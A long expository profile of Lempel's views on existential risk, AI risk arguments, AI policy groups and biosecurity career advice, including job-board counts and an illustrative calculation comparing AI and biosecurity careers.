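One choice is whether to concentrate on existential risks or on lesser catastrophes. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill 5 billion of the 8 billion people alive. Someone who counts only those 8 billion will consider it five-eighths as bad as extinction, and will work on nuclear war if its risk is even twice as easy to reduce. Someone who also counts later generations will consider extinction far worse than the war, because the 3 billion survivors could rebuild. Both outcomes easily pass the death-toll test that Lempel had used at Open Philanthropy, so the test does not distinguish between them. He hedged the point slightly, because a lesser catastrophe might still lead indirectly to an existential one.

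The other is whether to aim for a civilisation that just manages to survive or for one that flourishes as much as possible and outlasts the typical mammal species, which tends to last roughly a million years. People alive today would gain almost nothing from what happens on that timescale, so it is hard to justify spending much on the more ambitious goal without caring about the people who would live then.

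### His remarks on AI

Lempel's other forum comments on AI are short, and in several he only asks a question or supplies a reference. In the months after the exchange with Lifland, he asked a group of forecasters whether any answer from AI experts could change their minds, and whether, for example, a strong enough consensus against AGI by 2070 would move their forecast by 10 percentage points. Lifland, who was one of the forecasters, gave expert surveys little weight because researchers' answers had varied wildly with the wording of the question. He put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%, and said he might lower it to 70% if experts gave reasonably consistent answers averaging about 25%. Lempel did not offer a date of his own.

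He was similarly reticent about the probability of disaster. A survey asked AI researchers about the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and Lempel pointed out that some respondents were also asked directly about human extinction. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from AI in general and 10% for extinction because people fail to control it. The second figure should not be higher than the first, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction. The survey's author suggested that different people might have answered the two questions. Lempel used the figures only as some evidence that researchers had understood "extremely bad" to mean roughly extinction.

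In another thread he weakly recommended Katja Grace's case study of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering. He mentioned that the study includes an analogy to AI safety.

Lempel took a clearer position on research priorities. He disagreed with David Manheim's argument that effective altruists put too much into theoretical work, including theoretical AI safety, which relies more on mathematics and conceptual argument than on experiments with existing systems. Lempel guessed that fewer than 20 people were doing theoretical safety work full-time, and noted that two institutes known for theory, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had shrunk. Manheim answered that he was more worried about where the growth was going than about current numbers. Lempel's figure makes it hard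 to argue that theory was taking up a large share of the movement's people. Whether 20 was too many or too few depends on how much the next researcher could have contributed, which neither of them tried to estimate.

His 2026 comment on a survey was also about numbers. On 30 July, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) invited forum users to answer questions that a panel of 14 researchers had already answered. The results appeared in *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* by CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), which wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. One question asked whether extra work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than extra work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel leaned towards yes by 1.2 points and forum users leaned towards no by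 the same amount.

Lempel objected to the choice of panel. By his count, about five of the 14 members worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, one more worked on astronomical suffering, and at least one other was unusually focused on suffering. That is about half the panel, and he didn't think anybody would say that close to half of the core researchers in alignment worked on such problems. CaML had mentioned the bias among its caveats at the end, which Lempel thought was too late and too mild. A member of the group replied that this was fair and offered to make it clear at the top. Lempel himself gives a lot of weight to farmed animals, so he was probably not motivated by hostility to the panel's interests. His objection also doesn't show whether the panel was right.

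### The interview with Ben Garfinkel

Lempel has spent far more time on AI as an interviewer. He interviewed Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, for *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), published in July 2020. Garfinkel said in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that they had recorded it about a year earlier, so it reflects his thinking in about 2019.

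As host, Lempel discussed with Garfinkel several ways AI could affect the long run, including political instability and "lock-in", where some set of values or institutions becomes close to permanent. They then turned to the argument of philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom feared that an AI might quickly become so much more capable than people that nobody could correct it, and that even a small error in its goals could then be disastrous.

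Garfinkel no longer found this argument very compelling. He criticised its assumption of a "brain in a box", a single general intelligence that appears in a world with nothing else like it. If narrow systems instead become more general over time, people are less likely to be caught off guard. He also doubted that anyone living long before the industrial revolution could have done much to change its outcome, and thought the same might be true of AI today. A forum user replied that this comparison depends on the assumption that AI will develop slowly, and that even a moderate jump could allow one system to dominate the rest.

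Garfinkel still regarded AI safety and governance as high priorities. Because the work had been so neglected, he was unsure whether effective altruists had put too much into it. But he thought longtermists had deferred to one another too much and should have examined the arguments harder in the years after Bostrom's book. He also thought that, tractability aside, improving the future if humanity survives was probably more important than preventing extinction. Lempel raised the same choice in 2022, but said only that it may depend on how much one values future generations. He gave Garfinkel's conclusions a long hearing, but that is not evidence that he shared them.

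### Forethought and the Secure AI Project

Lempel now works mostly on AI. He advises people and organisations on the transition to AGI, but Forethought, where he is a board member, does not name them. Forethought's research addresses whether to prioritise survival or flourishing. In 2025 one of its researchers, William MacAskill, published a series of essays arguing that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because a future without one could still fall far short of what is possible.

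He is also associated with the Secure AI Project, which develops and promotes policies to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. Its co-founder and chief executive, Nick Beckstead, joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, the same year Lempel began leading its work on catastrophic risks. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the group as a sponsor of SB 53, a bill requiring large AI developers to be more open about safety. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, for instance by lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Thomas Woodside, the Secure AI Project's other co-founder, argued in a press release from Encode, another sponsor, that the bill would make the largest developers' safety practices visible.

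"Secure AI" helped shape amendments to a similar bill in Illinois in May 2026, along with Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The amendments clarified who could audit AI developers and what an audit should cover, and moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028. These are the group's positions, and Lempel does not seem to have published any AI policy proposals under his own name.

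### AI against biological risk

Lempel does not seem to have published an explicit ranking of AI against biological risk. Open Philanthropy put biosecurity first in 2015, but that was the foundation's ranking. In 2022 Lempel agreed with the overall message of Lifland's post, which was about future generations, but disputed the figures for animals and global health. He did not comment on the gap between $375 for AI and $1,000 for biological risk, which is less than a factor of three and far smaller than the likely errors in either number.

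In the wider discussion of the post, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a longtermist argument for prioritizing AI risk. He argued on Twitter that even the worst possible engineered pandemic would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild, whereas a hostile AI would kill everyone. If he is right, the more weight a person gives to future generations, the more they should prioritize AI over pandemics. This follows from the distinction Lempel made between extinction and lesser catastrophes, but Lempel did not draw that conclusion in his reply.

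Lempel's career has moved from biosecurity towards AI, by way of a 2024 role that covered both. This does not show that he considers AI the worse problem, because a job also depends on things like what the person already knows and who is hiring. He could be advising AI organisations today while still thinking that a pandemic is the more likely catastrophe, or that the next million dollars would do more good in biosecurity. His decision to work on existential risk at all is fairly strong evidence of what he believed, because he made it even though other causes motivated him more and probably suited his experience better. He has described no such conflict between AI and biosecurity, so his move between them is weaker evidence.

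## What he tells people choosing a cause and a career

Most of Lempel's public career advice comes from the second half of the 2017 interview, and nearly all of it concerns biosecurity. He admitted that he had never had a career in the field and could only describe what people he had met there seemed to have done. He said his best advice was not to be shy about contacting people whose careers you would like and asking how they got there.

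### What to study and where to work

In Wiblin and Lempel, he said that people entering the field should have at least some background in biology, which he lacked and wished he had. He singled out synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, because it might both create new risks and offer a quick way to develop vaccines and tests. But he didn't want to discourage people without a biology background, since he saw plenty of other work for them.

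He also wanted people who knew several disciplines. Universities divide research by department, and government agencies are divided along similar lines, so most people in biosecurity know only one part of it well. When he asked people who had spent their careers helping hospitals detect outbreaks what should change in vaccine development, they often didn't know enough to answer. Policymakers especially need this breadth because they have to choose between such areas. He advised people in any specialism to get to know colleagues in neighbouring ones, and to look at departments other than their own when choosing a university.

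A microbiologist may understand a pathogen very well without knowing how fast it would spread through a population or how people would react. An epidemiologist can estimate those things. Lempel thought the field needed more epidemiologists who cared about laboratory accidents and could work out whether a dangerous experiment was worth the risk. He suggested a PhD in epidemiology or the field training programme at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which prepares people to investigate outbreaks before anyone knows the cause.

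When he discussed careers, he looked for neglected jobs with leverage, where one person's effort could affect much larger resources. For example, a congressional committee staffer can influence a law, and an advocate can influence a government budget. He also mentioned DARPA and IARPA, two US agencies willing to fund risky research. He said too few social scientists were studying how to get scientists to take safety seriously when it feels like a chore. Journalists interested in pandemics would probably have to create their own jobs. Much of the vaccine work was in government or funded by it.

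Many of these jobs are in Washington, where Lempel lived from 2008 to 2010. He later wrote in a forum comment that it felt like a company town. He liked having so many friends in think tanks and Congress who were trying to change the world, but expected a lot of effective altruists to enjoy the city less than he had. For people who end up running an organisation, he recommended the book by the training company Manager Tools, especially its advice to hold regular one-on-one meetings with staff. He thought some of its guidance suited large corporations better than small nonprofits, so he suggested that managers of small organisations also read something aimed at start-ups and choose between the two where the advice conflicts.

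### Emergency medicine as training

Wiblin asked whether charities that send doctors to outbreaks, such as Doctors Without Borders, would be good places to work. Lempel thought people could learn a great deal there, partly because it is hard to campaign for better policy in an area you have never seen up close. But his instinct was that they would not be his first choice if he wanted to reduce pandemic risk.

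Besides preferring a planned international response, he thought visiting doctors might be able to do too little in the worst pandemics. He also considered their work less neglected than preparing for those pandemics, because the same doctors respond to smaller and more frequent outbreaks, which already attract attention. He expected more from persuading governments to fund the World Health Organization properly or create a new body to respond to outbreaks, and from finding ways to detect outbreaks sooner. He added that he wished he knew more about this area.

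On this view, medical training helps prevent a global catastrophe mainly if the doctor later moves into policy or research. Someone who loves clinical work and expects to stay in it would have less reason to choose medicine for that purpose, though it might still be an excellent way to save lives.

### Signs of good fit, and changing fields later

Personal fit is how well someone is likely to do in a job compared with others who might take it. Lempel was reluctant to generalise about it because the jobs differ so much, but he mentioned a few signs of good fit. The field had a particular need for good biologists and microbiologists. It also lacked people interested in both health and security, since most people prefer one or the other. Someone at ease with scientists and doctors as well as with military and law enforcement people could help the two groups talk to each other.

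Wiblin also asked what would happen to people who changed their minds halfway through a PhD. Lempel said it depended on what they had specialised in and how far they wanted to move. People with a scientific or medical background could often go into biotechnology or other health work, and sometimes into global poverty, while those on the security side could work on other security problems. People could still move to consulting or finance, but they would probably have spent some time on skills they no longer needed.

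### Many entry points, but few junior jobs

Wiblin suggested that biosecurity offered unusually many places to start, whereas nuclear security was largely closed to people outside the relevant countries' decision-making circles. Lempel agreed that nuclear security was fairly centralised. He said that most of its experts came from a small set of academic programmes and that the community was well organised. Biosecurity was more scattered, so people could take a wider variety of paths into it.

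It is harder for newcomers to find a way into biosecurity than into work on nuclear weapons. A student interested in nuclear weapons can find out which programmes the experts attended and apply to them. In biosecurity, Lempel said, each discipline often had its own conferences, which made it harder to build a network. He recommended the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship as a way round this for people early in their careers.

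Around the end of 2025, a young job-seeker started a debate on the EA Forum by arguing that biosecurity was easy to discover but hard to get a job in. The Emerging Leaders fellowship now required a master's degree, a doctorate in progress or at least three years of relevant experience. Another fellowship, on ending biological weapons, required a graduate degree or enrolment in a doctoral programme. Small nonprofits were too busy to train people and preferred to hire a former congressional staffer or a recent PhD in microbiology. The job-seeker said young people were still being told that they didn't need another degree.

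The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board doubted that employers were favouring experienced people, and counted the biosecurity roles it had posted in 2025:

| Experience level | Roles |
|---|---|
| Entry-level | 32 |
| Entry-level or junior (1 to 4 years) | 12 |
| Junior | 69 |
| Junior or mid-level (5 to 9 years) | 31 |
| Mid-level | 73 |
| Mid-level or senior (10 years or more) | 20 |
| Senior | 40 |
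| Several levels | 10 |

The first four rows add up to 144 of the 287 roles, so about half were open to people with no more than four years of experience. But only 44, or 15%, were tagged as entry-level. Another commenter pointed out that the people who get these jobs may have far more experience than the advertised requirements. The job-seeker replied that many of the entry-level listings were part-time projects or expression-of-interest forms, and that a young person without a PhD could realistically compete for only 5 to 10 of the positions open at the time.

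Both sides could be right, since one was counting advertisements and the other was estimating the chance of being hired. Neither point contradicts Lempel, whose claim was about the range of backgrounds the field could use. Most of the routes he described began with a graduate degree. The counts do show that it would be misleading to tell a 22-year-old who wants a job this year that the field has "many entry points." Nobody in the debate counted nuclear security jobs, so the debate doesn't test his comparison. One commenter also said that biosecurity policy depends on relationships with elite networks and is hard to enter from poorer countries, which is close to what Wiblin had said about nuclear weapons.

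Some of the ways into the field have changed since 2017. When Wiblin asked for impressive biotech start-ups, Lempel couldn't name one off the top of his head. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity* lists three that had recently raised money: Valthos ($30 million), Red Queen Bio ($15 million) and Aclid ($4 million). It also notes that the proposed US budget for 2026 would cut $361 million from BARDA, an agency that helps develop vaccines and treatments for emergencies. Lempel had recommended BARDA to job-seekers. Start-ups may not make up for the cut, because governments are also their most likely customers.

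Biosecurity may have more room for people who can start and run projects. *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more people work on it* reports that people at the forefront of the field had a clear plan and funding, but lacked entrepreneurial people who could take on a big project by themselves, with or without a background in biology. That puts less weight on a biology background than Lempel did in 2017, though it describes a small number of unusually independent people.

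### 80,000 Hours on problems and personal fit

80,000 Hours compares careers by "problem, solution, leverage, personal fit", as described in Hear This Idea's *Ben Todd on Choosing a Career and Defining Longtermism*. These factors are how important and neglected the problem is, how good the proposed solution is, how much leverage the job offers, and how well the person would do it. It makes sense to multiply them. Someone who would achieve nothing in a job has no impact there, however important the problem, and someone who would achieve twice as much as the next candidate can justify working on a somewhat less pressing problem.

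Fit is hard to judge in advance, so 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* recommends ranking the options by best guess and then testing them, starting with the quickest tests. The steps are 2 to 5 hours of reading, 2 to 20 hours of talking to people in the field, a project lasting one to four weeks, and finally an internship or graduate study. Lempel had recommended the second step to listeners.

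80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. By then Niel Bowerman had replaced Lempel as chief executive, after a search that began in late 2023, so the decision was not Lempel's. The head of its web programme explained on the EA Forum that the organisation still wanted people to think about how much difference one more person would make, and that it was far from settled which problems within AI deserved most attention. The organisation also kept listing biosecurity jobs, but the manager of its job board said that it selected roles for people who expected transformative AI in the coming years, and that other boards offered more variety to people without a firm view. Its recommendations therefore already include a judgement about AI, which matters to anyone using them to choose between AI and biosecurity.

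### An illustrative choice between AI and biosecurity

Estimates from October 2025 give a rough idea of how much fit would have to matter. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra (2025) put existential risk from AI at about 20 to 30% and from biology at about 1 to 3%. She did not give a single ratio, but the midpoints of her ranges, 25% and 2%, make the AI risk 12.5 times as large, and the ends of the ranges give ratios from 6.7 to 30.

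Suppose an operations manager has two job offers, one from an AI policy group and one from an organisation that stockpiles protective equipment. The value of each job is the size of the risk, times the share of it that an average extra worker would remove, times the manager's effectiveness relative to an average worker. If an average worker removes the same share of the risk in both fields, the manager would need to be 12.5 times as effective in biosecurity as in AI policy for the biosecurity job to be the better choice.

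The shares are probably not equal, because biosecurity is more neglected. An older estimate, cited on the forum by someone who works in biosecurity, had 18% of engaged effective altruists working on AI alignment and 4% on biosecurity, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. If doubling the workforce would remove the same share of the risk in either field, one extra person in biosecurity removes about 4.5 times as large a share. This adjustment is crude because it ignores everyone outside the movement, including government health officials and most staff at AI companies. The table shows how good the manager's fit for biosecurity would have to be, relative to AI, for biosecurity to be the better choice under this and two other assumptions. A figure below 1 means biosecurity is the better choice even if the manager is somewhat better suited to AI.

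| Existential risk from AI and from biology | Same share removed per worker | Share 4.5 times as large in biosecurity | Share 10 times as large in biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 3% | 6.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 25% and 2% | 12.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 30% and 1% | 30 | 6.7 | 3 |

Cotra thought a number of generalists, who are good at things like operations, research and writing, should probably switch from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. Going by the midpoints, someone equally suited to both should switch only if an extra generalist would reduce biosecurity risk by a share more than 12.5 times as large as the share of AI risk they would remove. This is possible if, as she believed, biosecurity has plenty of straightforward work that would make a big difference and AI has much less of it outside technical research. Lempel made a similar point in 2017, when he said that in many neglected areas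 nobody knew what research would be useful, whereas biosecurity had many concrete things to do.

She also thought switching should appeal especially to engineers and physical scientists, and to people who wanted clear feedback on technical problems but were not suited to machine learning research. She warned that biology was not her field and that she was partly relying on others' views of how large the risk was. Julian Hazell seconded the recommendation for generalists in *JulianHazell's quick takes*, though he admitted that he hadn't thought about it a great deal either.

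The replies to Cotra suggest that even her wide ranges may be too narrow. When Lifland asked what the biology figure covered, Cotra guessed that it included people using AI to make biological weapons, but not a hostile AI using them to take over. Defences against pandemics could help with both, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to biosecurity. Lifland also pointed out that the comparison left out other reasons to work on AI, such as preventing coups or making a good future better. The philosopher David Thorstad saw little evidence that biology posed an existential risk at all. If the risk were 0.1%, the risk from AI would be 250 times as large. A biosecurity grantmaker answered with the example of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, which might evade immune systems. All these figures exclude catastrophes that people would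 recover from, so someone using Lempel's 2017 test of hundreds of millions of deaths would need different ones.

The example also assumes that both employers have already made an offer. If a new graduate had a 50% chance of finding a job in AI and a 10% chance in biosecurity, every number in the table would be five times as high, and the middle case would rise from 2.8 to 14. For such a graduate, the shortage of junior jobs could matter more than the whole adjustment for neglectedness.

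### How certain to be

Deferring to people who have worked on these problems for years can be risky, though it's natural when the numbers are this uncertain. *Leaning into EA disillusionment*, a forum post by someone working on AI policy, describes newcomers who assume that effective altruists have worked everything out, change careers because of this, and discover years later that the arguments were weaker than they thought. The post recommends caution about claims that AI and biology are the biggest existential risks, and even more caution about any claim that "you, personally" should do something in particular. People should not devote a whole career to someone else's idea if they don't understand why it's good.

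The post reassured readers that many capable people, including some with prestigious jobs in the movement, had gone through this kind of disillusionment. Lempel was running 80,000 Hours when he replied, apparently in mid-2022, that even people who hadn't were "often a lot more uncertain" about many things than most newcomers would guess, though not about everything.

Such people can still seem confident, and Lempel explained why in a comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. Another user had written that most effective altruists they knew were about 100% sure that their work was good for the long-term future. Lempel thought this was true of very few of those he had worked with, if any, though he called them a biased sample. He suggested that people believe their work does more good than harm in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes. They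 also know of no easy way to find out if they are wrong, so they expect to keep believing it for the near future. To others, this can look like certainty about the result, even when they are quite unsure of it.

Someone else in the discussion compared a person's work to a series of coin flips, each slightly more likely to help than to harm. If each project has a 55% chance of helping, someone who completes 100 independent projects of equal size has about an 82% chance of helping more often than harming. The same commenter doubted that real careers fit this model, because one very bad project can outweigh many good ones and projects are rarely independent. If they all depend on the same view of AI risk and that view is wrong, most of them may fail together.
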